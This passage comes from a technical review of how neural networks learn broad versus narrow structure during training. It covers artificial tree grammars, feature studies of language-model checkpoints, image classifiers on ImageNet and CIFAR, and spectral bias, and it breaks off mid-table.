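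Each level has v = 32 symbols, and each symbol can be replaced by any of m = 8 pairs. The researchers draw these rules at random once and keep them fixed. No pair belongs to two symbols, so 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs are legal at each level. The model has to predict the last token from the other seven.

The last token has one neighbour that comes from the same symbol directly above it. Two more tokens share a symbol with it one level higher, and the other four are related to it only through the root. A model that learns more levels can therefore use more of the sentence to rule out possibilities:

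| Levels learned | Tokens the model can use | Possible last tokens, on average | Training sentences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 32 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 8.7 | 256 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.1 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.7 | 131,072 |

The numbers in the last column are scales, not exact thresholds, because the theory leaves a constant factor open. They come from comparing the correlation between tokens with sampling noise. The correlation is how much more or less often two tokens occur together than they would by chance. Each additional level in the tree adds two random choices among eight alternatives, one on each branch, and weakens the correlation eightfold. The noise arises because some pairs of tokens occur together more or less often by accident in a limited sample. It shrinks only with the square root of the number of sentences, so detecting a correlation eight times weaker takes 64 times as many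 sentences.

At that rate, the third level would require about a million sentences. The model needs fewer because, once it has learned to treat the eight pairs that stand for the same symbol as interchangeable, it can pool their counts and use correlations between symbols and tokens, which are stronger than those between distant tokens. From the second level upwards, the number of sentences needed is then proportional to v·m^(ℓ+1), where ℓ is the level. For the third level, this gives 32 × 8⁴ = 131,072.

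Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* that the lowest level is an exception. The model has no hidden symbols to infer there and only needs to see the legal pairs, so the number is v·m = 256. A model that memorised whole sentences would need to see all roughly 67 million legal ones.

Experiments support this order. When Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on increasingly large data sets, the loss fell in steps, at data set sizes near those predicted. When they limited the number of tokens that a model could use, the loss stopped falling at the corresponding step, so the drops came from using more of the sentence.

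Luo and colleagues found the same sequence during a single training run, in which the model received new sentences at every step. They used a four-level grammar and varied the number of alternatives per symbol from six to ten. The time needed to learn each level changed roughly as the formula predicts. Networks with fewer layers learned the higher levels more slowly, and a one-layer network did not learn to use the full context within the training time. Making a two-layer network wider did not help, which suggests that the higher levels require depth.

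Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, show that convolutional networks improve faster with more data than transformers do, although both learn the hierarchy one level at a time. A convolutional network combines neighbouring tokens and reuses the same weights at every position, which matches the way the grammar builds sentences.

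The theory describes a plausible way to learn such a grammar but does not derive this learning process from gradient descent. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), which develops a similar theory for a supervised task, acknowledges this gap and describes a mathematical account of gradient descent in deep networks as far beyond the current state of the field.

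Cagnetta and Wyart also trained transformers on lines from Shakespeare's plays and on Wikipedia articles. The amount of training data at which the loss stopped improving depended on the length of the context the model could use. This fits the idea that more data lets a model use more distant words, but it does not show which categories the models had learned.

### Why the two grammars give different orders

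In the tree grammar, the highest symbols are the most abstract. A symbol just above the tokens stands for 8 token pairs, the next one up for 512 four-token strings, and the root for about 2.1 million sentences. The model learns these symbols from the bottom up. A researcher could reasonably describe this as learning specific things before abstract ones, while the order is reversed in the grammar with M, N, P and Q.

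The two hierarchies represent different relations. The categories M, N, P and Q, with their halves and quarters, sort words into kinds, just as a robin is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. The tree grammar divides sentences into parts, just as "the robin" is a part of "the robin sings". The top level of the word hierarchy therefore holds the broadest categories, while the top of a sentence's tree is the whole sentence.

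In a taxonomy, many examples usually support the broadest distinction. Every sentence is evidence that a Q word follows a P word, whichever quarter the words come from. In a tree of parts, the root influences any single token only through a chain of random choices that each weaken the signal. In the three-level example, the last token's correlation with a token that shares only the root with it is 64 times weaker than its correlation with its neighbour. A network that learns the strongest signals first will therefore start at the top of the taxonomy and at the bottom of the tree.

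In one training run, Jones and McClelland's transformer learned to use the nearest word before it learned to use the one further back. Once it used that earlier word, it separated plants from animals before it separated oak from pine.

"Strongest first" has slightly different meanings in these theories, however. In the linear theory, the model has access to all the data from the beginning, and it learns a weak mode slowly because the mode's growth rate depends on its current size. In the theory of the tree grammar, the model learns a weak signal slowly because it needs more examples to distinguish the signal from chance. A large language model constantly sees new text and has many layers that need to grow together, so either or both of these factors could limit how fast it learns.

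### Single words before concepts in larger models

Most studies of larger models have tracked features instead of groups of words. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers infer what a feature responds to from the texts that activate it most strongly.

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240, of a Japanese–English language model with 1.8 billion parameters. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. They sorted the first 100 features from each checkpoint by hand. A feature counted as token-level if it responded to a single token, such as "cat", and as concept-level if it responded to expressions with the same meaning, such as "cat" and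 the Japanese word for cat, or with related meanings, such as "cat" and "dog".

At step 100, most features responded to what looked like random fragments of text. Token-level features became more common towards the middle of training, and one feature at step 10,000 responded only to the word "known". Concept-level features became more common later. By the end, one feature responded to passages that define a term, and another to descriptions of a substance's colour, smell or state.

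The languages that features responded to changed in a similar way. Inaba and colleagues classified all the features automatically and found that, in the middle of training, many responded to only English or only Japanese text. Later, more features responded to text in both languages, this time with a shared meaning.

Bayazit and colleagues also found Pythia's shift from specific tokens to grammar in OLMo and BLOOM, two other open models with about a billion parameters each. They used a crosscoder, which learns one shared dictionary of features for several checkpoints, so they could follow the same feature over time. In OLMo, more abstract features, such as those for plural nouns that describe jobs or skills, kept emerging until 3 trillion tokens. BLOOM, a multilingual model, had an English-only feature for main verbs early in training and later used features that worked across languages,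 including one for the relative pronouns "que", "that" and "who".

This merging across languages was incomplete. By the end of BLOOM's training, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many of the most important features, but Arabic and Hindi shared fewer. Most of what Hindi had in common with the other languages was punctuation.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models learn word forms and meanings. It tested whether Pythia models prefer the correct form of a word, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". This preference started to develop before about 100 million tokens of training and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. The models' representations of the same words began to grow more similar to their final versions well after 1 billion tokens, and this similarity levelled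 off only after 100 billion. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 showed the same order, with the preference for correct forms levelling off between 10 and 100 billion tokens and the similarity of representations at around 2 trillion.

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn word forms before meaning. But they measure meaning indirectly, by recording when a representation stops changing. A model might distinguish animals from plants long before its representation of "cat" stops changing.

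### Is this the reverse of progressive differentiation?

Linguists have proposed that children learn language in either order, broad patterns first or narrow ones first. On one account, children learn broad grammatical patterns, apply them too widely and then restrict them. On the other, they start with patterns for individual words, such as who does what to whom with "kick", and only later generalise to all verbs of action. The results from the artificial grammar with M, N, P and Q fit the broad-first account, while those from the feature studies look more like the word-by-word one.

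The two sets of results do not directly conflict. The "-ists" detector in Pythia is simple to compute and stands for a narrow category, but a feature that is harder to compute is not necessarily broader. A detector for "cat" in two languages still stands for one kind of animal. Inaba and colleagues' label "concept-level" covers both this detector and a feature shared by "cat" and "dog", so an increase in concept-level features does not show whether the model learned "animal" before or after "pet".

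The apparent order also depends on what researchers measure. In the linear theory, the starting weights are tiny, so all the items start with almost the same representation and learning can only separate them. A language model starts with a different random embedding for each token, so "oak" and "pine" already differ before training, and the model has to learn which tokens to treat alike. Its predictions, however, start out almost the same for every input and become different as it learns. A study of predictions may therefore find groups splitting while a study of internal features finds tokens merging, even in the same model.

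The growing overlap between languages is the strongest evidence for merging, since the model seems to start with separate English and Japanese features and then combine some of them. But this could also happen because the model learns the strongest signals first. The difference between English and Japanese affects nearly every token, so it is one of the broadest distinctions the model could learn. The training text gives much weaker evidence that "cat" and its Japanese equivalent mean the same thing, because the two words rarely occur in the same contexts. On this reading, the model first learns to separate the languages and then learns similarities in meaning across them. None of the feature studies measured the strength of these signals, so this explanation is untested.

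The selection of features limits the evidence both for and against broad categories coming first. Inaba and colleagues examined 100 features, about 0.3% of each dictionary. Bayazit and colleagues chose features for their effect on subject–verb agreement, which depends on whether a noun is singular or plural, so a feature for "animal" was unlikely to appear. Sparse autoencoders might also miss a broad distinction that a model represents through the overall arrangement of its words rather than a single direction, as in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's data, where most single modes had no clear meaning.

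*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* concludes that language models certainly do not first learn to assemble pieces of words and then learn grammar. Results from an artificial grammar with about 170 whole words cannot support such a confident claim, and the early detector for "-ists" in Pythia is a reason to doubt it.

Direct evidence about large models is scarce. None of these studies follows a taxonomy such as animal, bird and robin through the checkpoints of a model with a billion or more parameters. The closest result may come from a study by Yang Xu and colleagues, as summarised by Shirin Abkenar and colleagues. Midway through training, features that had resembled random noise gathered into distinct regions that separated, for example, verbs from nouns. That is a broad distinction, but the summary does not compare its timing with that of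 narrower ones.

In 2025, Jones and McClelland called the way language models acquire concepts during training "largely unexplored". They compared their small transformer with ten larger, fully trained language models by measuring how similar the eight living things were to one another in each model's embeddings. The average correlation was 0.73, so the larger models ended up with a similar arrangement of the eight words. Jones and McClelland think those models probably also reached it by progressive differentiation, but they did not test this on checkpoints.

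## Do image classifiers tell groups of classes apart before individual classes?

Unlike text, the standard image collections come with a taxonomy. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, come from the narrowest categories in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from broad to narrow. Researchers can therefore train a network on the individual classes and measure at each checkpoint how well it separates the larger groups. In the best-controlled experiments, networks separate large groups long before they approach their final accuracy on single classes. Some earlier evidence is weaker than it looks, because broad groups are easier to guess correctly and photographs already fall partly into these groups before any training.

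### Blocks in the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each answer the network can give. If a network mistakes six photographs of robins for finches, the cell in the robin row and the finch column contains 6. Correct answers are on the diagonal. When similar classes are next to each other in the table, mistakes between them form square blocks along the diagonal.

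In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) sorted the ImageNet classes in this way for several fully trained networks. More than 98% of the mistakes fell within two blocks, one for natural objects such as plants and animals and one for artifacts such as vehicles and devices. About half of the classes are artifacts, so random mistakes would fall within the two blocks only about half the time.

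The researchers then trained AlexNet, the design that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and drew the matrix after each epoch. The two large blocks were visible after the first epoch. After the second, they were more distinct and contained subgroups. By the end, most mistakes confused classes within the same narrow group. This looks like progressive differentiation, but one epoch covers about 1.2 million images, and the matrices cannot show what happened during an epoch. The group scores also include lucky guesses.

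Alsallakh and colleagues found that the feature detectors in AlexNet's early layers changed little after the first two epochs, while those in later layers kept changing. A simple classifier that used only the early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the whole network did. The researchers concluded that early layers learn to separate the groups and later layers the classes.

To exploit this, they attached extra branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers. They trained each branch to sort the images into groups, three at the first layer and more at later ones. They removed the branches after training, so the final network was no larger than the original. Its top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five highest-ranked classes, was 13.0%, compared with 19.6% for the standard AlexNet.

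This result shows that group labels can help a network during training, but not that the standard AlexNet, which never receives such labels, learns the groups first. The branches also send an error signal straight to the early layers, which could help regardless of the labels, and the experiment had no branches with random groups to test this.

A network that quickly learns the groups by itself should gain little from group labels in the long run. *Integrating domain knowledge* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) reports this result on CIFAR-100, a set of small images whose 100 classes form 20 superclasses of five. Training with the class hierarchy was much faster at first, but the lead almost vanished after the first half of training, and the final accuracy was 54.6% with the hierarchy and 55.4% without it. On ImageNet, the hierarchy raised accuracy from 49.1% to 54.2%. Both figures are below the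 57.4% that Alsallakh and colleagues reported for the standard AlexNet, so the hierarchy may have made up for a weak training method.

### How a step on one image affects others

When gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss on one image, the loss on other images changes too. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Stiffness*. If g1 and g2 are the gradients for two images, a small gradient step of size ε on the first image changes the loss on the second by about −ε(g1·g2). With g1 = (3, 4), g2 = (4, 3) and ε = 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.25 on the first image and 0.24 on the second. One version of stiffness is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which here is 24/25, or 0.96. It is positive when learning one image lowers the loss on the other and negative when it raises it.

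Fort and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, without superclass labels, to about 60% accuracy. Stiffness was highest between images of the same class. It was lower between images that shared only a superclass, and between images that were both of living or both of non-living things, but in both cases it was still above the average for different classes.

A training step on a photograph of a trout therefore tends to help the network with sharks, which belong to the same superclass. Every image of a fish helps the network separate fish from everything else, while mainly images of trout and sharks help it separate those two classes. This could explain why the network learns the broader distinction first, much as linear networks learn distinctions sooner when more items support them.

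However, the experiments do not show that order directly. On CIFAR-100, stiffness within the groups was above the average throughout training, with no sign that the network learned the broad groups first. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, the first training steps helped only with images of the same class, and later steps also helped with other classes. Once a network started to overfit, stiffness fell towards zero even within a class, because the network was then learning details of single images.

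### Natural and man-made things after one epoch

Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, treat the confusion matrix as a graph of classes, with a link wherever the network mistakes one class for another. Their method, GRAPHIC, also builds such a graph for hidden layers by training a linear classifier on each layer's output to reproduce the network's own answers. They applied it to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and a vision transformer, both trained on CIFAR-100.

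Fröhlich and colleagues tested whether a grouping matches the mistakes by calculating its assortativity, which is close to 1 if nearly all the mistakes stay within the groups and about 0 if the groups make no difference. For ResNet-50, the assortativity of natural versus man-made things was already fairly high after one epoch and kept rising. For the 20 official superclasses it also rose but stayed low, which they attribute to the superclasses spreading the mammals over several groups, such as "small mammals" and "large carnivores". A division into six more intuitive groups, such as land animals and plants, had an assortativity close to that of the two-way split. In the vision transformer, groups such as animals and trees also became clearer during training.

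After that first epoch, ResNet-50 named the correct class for only 3.14% of images. A few answers dominated, especially "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum". When the researchers changed the order of the training images, "road" replaced "sea" and "bear" replaced "possum". At this stage, the network may have been sorting photographs only by overall appearance, using one class name for regular patterns, one for smooth expanses and one for furry things.

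### Why two groups are easier to get right

Fröhlich and colleagues count 70 of the 100 classes as natural and 30 as man-made. A classifier that guesses at random picks the right class 1% of the time, but it picks a class from the right group 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so 58% is the baseline for accuracy on the two groups.

This can be misleading. A classifier could have the same class accuracy as ResNet-50, 3.14% after one epoch and 70.26% at the end, but make mistakes that fall at random on the other 99 classes. It would have learned nothing about groups beyond what it had learned about single classes.

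| | Guessing | After epoch 1 | At the end | Progress by epoch 1, uncorrected | Progress by epoch 1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | 1% | 3.1% | 70.3% | 4% | 3% |
| 20 superclasses | 5% | 7.1% | 71.5% | 10% | 3% |
| natural or man-made | 58% | 58.9% | 87.4% | 67% | 3% |

Once we correct for chance, the classifier no longer appears to learn the two-way split before the individual classes. To make this correction, we subtract the guessing level from both the early and final scores, then divide the early score by the final one. The uncorrected column shows the ratio without this subtraction, which makes the classifier appear to have learned the split well before the classes.

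This works for any grouping. If P is the accuracy on classes and e is the chance that a mistake lands in the right group, the accuracy on groups is P + (1 − P)e. Subtracting the guessing level, where P is 0.01, leaves (P − 0.01)(1 − e). The factor (1 − e) is the same at every checkpoint, so it cancels when we divide. The halfway rule has the same effect because it measures progress from the starting score.

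A network early in training does not guess evenly, however. One that answered "possum" for every image would get the class right for 1% of images and the group right for 70%, well above the 58% expected from even guessing. Calculating the guessing level from the network's own answers corrects for this. In this example, all of the answers and 70% of the images are in the natural group, so chance would give 70% and the corrected score is zero.

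This objection applies less to the assortativity that Fröhlich and colleagues report. They averaged the mistakes over pairs of classes, which reduces the effect of group size, and repeated the calculation with classes assigned to groups at random. Random groups of 70 and 30 classes gave values slightly below zero throughout training. Chance therefore does not explain the early split between natural and man-made classes, but we cannot tell from the size of the split how much of it the network learned.

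### Real groups against random groups

In *Hypernym Bias*, the most thorough test of whether classifiers learn groups before individual classes, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained four networks on the 1,000 ImageNet classes: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and MobileNet-V3. At each epoch, they replaced each predicted class with the group that contains it, so a terrier classified as a spaniel counted as correct for "animal".

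They compared these groups with random groups of the same sizes. For example, they divided the classes into 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others, and then into three random sets of 522, 398 and 80 classes. Both divisions have the same guessing level, so any difference must come from the way the classes are grouped. The table gives the number of epochs that ResNet-50 needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy:

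| Classes | Number of groups | WordNet groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 3 | 6 | 64 |
| all | 7 | 25 | 109 |
| animals only | 2 | 6 | 46 |
| animals only | 7 | 20 | 109 |
| animals only | 18 | 48 | 114 |

In every row, the network reached the mark much earlier for WordNet groups than for random groups. In a further test with 72 groups taken directly from one level of the tree, it needed 31 epochs, compared with 114 for random groups. The other three networks also learned the three broad groups faster than random ones. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 learned the 20 superclasses faster than random groups too, but by a smaller margin.

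For the three broad groups, Malashin and colleagues also subtracted the score expected from guessing. Random groups then followed the same curve as single classes, as expected from the calculation above, but the WordNet groups still scored much higher.

As the groups get smaller, the time for random groups of animals rises from 46 to 114 epochs, purely because guessing becomes harder. This also explains part of the increase from 6 to 48 epochs for WordNet groups. But the network's advantage on WordNet groups over random ones also shrinks, from learning them almost eight times as fast when there are two groups to about 2.4 times as fast when there are eighteen. We would expect this if the network learned the broadest groups first, then narrower ones, then classes.

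Using 95% of final accuracy as the mark also makes learning of the groups look more complete than it is. ResNet-50 ended at 97.7% accuracy on the three groups, so it reached the mark at about 92.8%, when it was still making three times as many mistakes as at the end. Malashin and colleagues found that, relative to its final value, the error rate was higher for the groups than for the classes during the first 10 to 20 epochs and similar after that. Most of the gain in group accuracy comes early, but it keeps improving until training ends.

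Their results contradict the idea that early layers tell the groups apart. Simple classifiers trained on the output of each layer of ResNet-50 did better at deeper layers, for both groups and classes, and no intermediate layer came close to the top one. Alsallakh and colleagues may have found something different because they studied AlexNet, a much shallower network.

Malashin and colleagues also compared the distances between classes inside the network with those in WordNet. The match grew rapidly over the first five epochs, peaked at a correlation of about 0.6 in the top layers midway through training, and then declined. They link the decline to neural collapse, a state in which all training images of a class end up at almost the same point and the classes are equally far apart. If a network fully reached this state, its class distances would no longer reflect the WordNet hierarchy, so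 the order in which it learned distinctions could not be inferred from the finished network.

### Training with coarser labels, or none

The networks above were trained to separate individual classes. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) studies training with broader labels. In its theoretical model, an easy image contains one feature common to its whole superclass and another found only in its subclass, while a hard image lacks the common feature. Common features appear in more images, so they are easier to learn. The paper proves that a small convolutional network trained only on superclass labels learns the common features well but not the rarer ones. For example, a network can learn to label images "cat" or "dog" without learning much about what distinguishes the breeds.

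Researchers trained a vision transformer on a larger version of ImageNet with labels from different levels of WordNet, then on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. The finest labels gave the best final accuracy. Starting with only about 1,000 broader labels was hardly better than training on the standard ImageNet alone, even though the larger version has about ten times as many images. Learning broad groups first therefore does not guarantee that a network will go on to learn finer ones.

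The network that Yang and colleagues trained on merged labels did group images by their original classes. But the merged classes, such as airplanes and dogs, share few features, so the network had to learn what each class looks like before it could give them the same label.

A network trained without labels can learn to tell individual photographs apart before it learns to group them by class. Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 with VICReg, which creates altered versions of each photograph and trains the network to give them similar representations while keeping those of different photographs spread out. The network soon learned to group altered versions of the same photograph, and did so almost perfectly by the end of training. Groups matching the 100 classes formed more slowly. By the end, 41% of training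 images had representations closest to the average for their own class.

The network first learned to tell single photographs apart because the loss rewards doing so. Grouping them by class was a side effect that Ben-Shaul and colleagues attribute mainly to the part of the loss that spreads representations out. Accuracy on the 100 classes and the 20 superclasses improved throughout training in every layer, but Ben-Shaul and colleagues do not establish whether the network learned the classes or the superclasses first.

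Their way of comparing levels would also make this hard to judge, because they divide each accuracy by its value before training. Suppose accuracy rose from 1% to 41% on classes and from 5% to 60% on superclasses. Dividing would give a 41-fold gain for classes and only a 12-fold gain for superclasses. But classes would have made 40% of the possible improvement over their starting accuracy, and superclasses 58%.

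Kokilepersaud, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *HEX*, followed another label-free method on CIFAR-100 for 450 epochs. The representations of images from the same superclass became more similar to one another than to those of other images, and this difference kept growing over hundreds of epochs. The researchers did not compare superclasses with single classes, and they saved a checkpoint only every 50 epochs, so the first one is too late to test which level appears first.

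### Groups that exist before training

Even an untrained network can separate some groups, because the photographs themselves differ. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, measured this for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match photographs with captions. They represented each WordNet concept by the average of its images and checked whether concepts were closer to their own descendants than to unrelated concepts. "Dog", for example, should be closer to "labrador" than to "car". Their measure is the percentage of unrelated concepts that break this rule. As a control, they repeated it with the tree shuffled:

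| Image representation | Violations | With the tree shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| untrained CLIP | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| trained CLIP | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| random numbers | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Raw pixels break the rule about half as often with the real tree as with a shuffled one, so the photographs already reflect part of the hierarchy. The untrained network leaves this structure roughly unchanged, and training makes it much stronger.

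Before training, CLIP's text embeddings break the rule far more often than its image embeddings do, and the violations become rare only after training. Photographs of different dog breeds have similar colours and shapes, but the words "labrador" and "dog" start out as unrelated random numbers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the text embeddings acquire the hierarchy from the images. A photograph of a labrador may have the caption "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so training pulls the embedding of "dog" towards the average embedding of all dog photographs. They proved this for a simplified model in which the image embeddings are fixed.

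An image classifier therefore has a head start on broad groups that a language model lacks. Linear theory predicts that this head start speeds up learning, since networks learn faster along directions in which the inputs vary strongly. Malashin and colleagues compare WordNet groups with random groups of the same sizes, but the classes in a random group, such as teapots and terriers, have no common look. Their comparison shows that networks learn real groups sooner, but it does not separate the effect of meaning from that of visual similarity. A stricter control would group classes by the similarity of their pixels, whether or not they are related in WordNet.

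Colour may be one cue that separates broad groups. When Alsallakh and colleagues converted the ImageNet test images to greyscale, the precision of the trained network GoogLeNet fell by 60 percentage points for fruit and 67 for prepared dishes. Many of the mistakes involved other groups, such as tableware and fish. Colour matters less for some groups. Shape and pose distinguish birds, mammals and insects, and the background helps to identify fish.

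Some confusions in CIFAR-100 also come from how people took the photographs. Fröhlich and colleagues noticed that ResNet-50 often confused maples with oaks, and that the maples in the collection tend to have autumn leaves. They recoloured three autumn maples green, and the network no longer identified any of them as a maple. Its early layers also confused flatfish with men, because many flatfish photographs show an angler holding up the fish.

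Training on equally broad groups can produce very different representations. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 groups. When they derived the groups from the representations of an already trained network, training on as few as eight groups produced representations at least as similar to human and macaque brain activity as training on all 1,000 classes did. When they derived the groups from raw pixels, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, the similarity was lower than for an untrained network. An early split between two large sets of images could therefore reflect either kind of grouping. Malashin and colleagues tested whether networks learn groups first because they can recognise them from the coarse, low-frequency content of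 a photograph. They found no sign that recognising groups depended less on fine detail early in training.

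## Is the preference for low frequencies and simple functions the same effect?

Malashin and colleagues could not trace the early learning of broad groups to the coarse, low-frequency content of photographs. But "low frequency" can also describe a function that varies slowly with its input, and their test did not address that meaning. Networks tend to fit such functions before rapidly varying ones. They also tend to use averages and pairwise correlations before more complex statistics, and to resemble a linear classifier before they do anything more complicated. Researchers describe all of these as simplicity biases. They are related, because in each case gradient descent starts with patterns that are strong in the data. But they are different effects, because one can occur without the others and each puts broad classes first under different conditions.

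### Slow waves before fast ones

*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces spectral bias with the example of a network learning sin(x) + sin(2x), the sum of a slow wave and one with twice its frequency. Early in training, the network's output is close to sin(x) alone, and the faster wave appears only later.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, measured by the share of each wave's target height it had reproduced, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one. This is surprising because, in theory, linear networks with a hidden layer learn stronger patterns sooner.

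They also added a wave to the labels of handwritten digits as noise. Low-frequency noise made the network worse at predicting the true labels. High-frequency noise had little effect on its best score, because the network learned the true labels before it began to fit the noise. The best time to stop training was therefore partway through, at about step 200 in a related experiment.

*Spectral methods* (2026), a review, credits both groups with discovering the effect at the same time. Later work found it in many other settings. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports it for other training algorithms, such as L-BFGS, and *FreIE* (2025) reports it for linear and nonlinear time-series models.

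The order in which frequencies are learned depends on the learning method. The Jacobi method, a standard step-by-step procedure for solving equations, removes high-frequency errors first. Xu and colleagues solved a physics equation by using a network to find the low-frequency part of the solution and the Jacobi method to fill in the rest.

### Why the fast wave takes longer

The clearest explanation applies to very wide networks, in which each weight barely changes during training. As in Fort and colleagues' stiffness experiments, how much a gradient step on one input changes the output for another depends on the dot product of their gradients. In a very wide network, these dot products stay almost constant. The table of dot products for all pairs of inputs is called the neural tangent kernel.

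Suppose the product is 1 for a photograph of a robin with itself, 1 for a photograph of a canary with itself, and 0.8 for the two together. If the output is too low by the same amount on both, correcting it on one also reduces the error on the other, and the error shrinks at a rate of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If the output is too low on one and too high by the same amount on the other, the corrections mostly cancel, and the error shrinks at a rate of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The network therefore learns what the two birds have in common nine times as fast as it learns to tell them apart.

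Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this. The error splits into components, and each shrinks as e^(−λt) with its own rate λ. A low-frequency wave has a large λ because it needs similar corrections at neighbouring inputs, while a high-frequency wave has a small λ because it needs opposite corrections at nearby inputs.

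According to *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), the learning time in wide two-layer networks grows with the square of the frequency. If a slow wave has frequency 1 and λ = 1, a wave with frequency 5 has λ = 1/25 = 0.04. The share of each wave still to be learned is then:

| Time | Slow wave, e^(−t) | Fast wave, e^(−0.04t) |
|---|---|---|
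| 0.69 | 50% | 97% |
| 3 | 5% | 89% |
| 17.3 | almost 0% | 50% |
| 75 | almost 0% | 5% |

These shares do not depend on how tall each wave is, which explains the result of Rahaman and colleagues. As in linear networks, the order can change if progress is measured in absolute terms. If the fast wave were ten times as tall as the slow one, at time 3 the network would have learned 11% of it, a height of 1.13, compared with 0.95 for the slow wave.

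The exact rates depend on the network. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) derives a formula in which each gradient step multiplies a component's error by 1 − 2ελ, where ε is the learning rate. In this network, each component's fourth derivative equals the component divided by λ. The fourth derivative of sin(ωx) is ω⁴·sin(ωx), so λ is 1/ω⁴. A wave with five times the frequency therefore takes about 625 times as long to learn, instead of 25 times.

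Some networks have a much weaker bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that units with a kink, such as ReLU, weaken it because they can represent functions that are not smooth. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews networks that learn the shape of their activation functions. The values of λ fall off less steeply in these networks, so they learn fast waves sooner, but their training can be less stable.

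Low frequencies do not always come first, either. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) analyses very deep networks whose weights stay near their starting values, and finds that they favour the principal modes of the data, the directions along which the inputs vary most. For inputs on a line, these modes are often low-frequency waves. But if a first layer converts the inputs into waves centred on some higher frequency, the network learns frequencies near that one before lower ones. Spectral bias therefore looks like a special case of learning along the directions of greatest variation in the data.

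### The frequency of a function and the frequency of an image

Xu and colleagues warn against confusing image frequency with response frequency. Image frequency describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so a blank wall has a low frequency and a sharp edge has a high one. Spectral bias concerns response frequency, which describes how quickly the network's output changes as the pixel values change.

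The two preferences coincide when a network stores a photograph by returning the colour at each position, because the function it learns is the photograph, but they do not coincide in a classifier. A classifier that adds up the brightness of alternate columns and subtracts the rest responds to the finest stripes an image can contain, yet its output changes smoothly with every pixel. Conversely, a rule that answers "yes" when a black-and-white image has an odd number of white pixels reverses its answer when any one pixel changes. Its output therefore varies with the input at the highest possible frequency, even when the image is almost blank. Xu and colleagues cite this rule as one on which networks generalise poorly.

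An image classifier has thousands of inputs, so computing its response frequencies exactly is not feasible. Xu and colleagues instead split each image's label into two parts. The low-frequency part is a weighted average of the labels of similar images, and the high-frequency part is the remainder. They split the network's outputs in the same way. In a network trained on handwritten digits and two trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the error fell much faster for the low-frequency part than for the high-frequency part.

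The procedure also shows how spectral bias could favour broad classes. If the images most similar to a photograph of a robin show various birds and other animals, averaging their labels preserves "animal" but blurs "robin", so the broad label is the low-frequency part. But if the most similar images show toy kites against a blue sky, averaging blurs "animal" too.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found spectral bias in modern classifiers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training methods that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower ones close to the images of each class. On ImageNet, the learned function had higher frequencies for classes with more varied images.

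Networks may learn low frequencies before high ones for both kinds of frequency, as *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) concludes from earlier studies. But Malashin and colleagues' result concerns only image frequency, so it does not count against spectral bias as an explanation for why networks learn groups early.

### Averages before shapes

Spectral bias concerns the function a network learns, while the distributional simplicity bias concerns which statistics of the data it uses. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) tested the latter in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* by building three imitations of CIFAR-10. The simplest contained random images that matched the averages and pairwise correlations of each class but had no other structure. The other two came from progressively better image generators.

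They trained the same network, a ResNet-18, on the real images and on each imitation, always starting from the same weights and testing on real photographs:

| Training images | Matches training on real images for |
|---|---|
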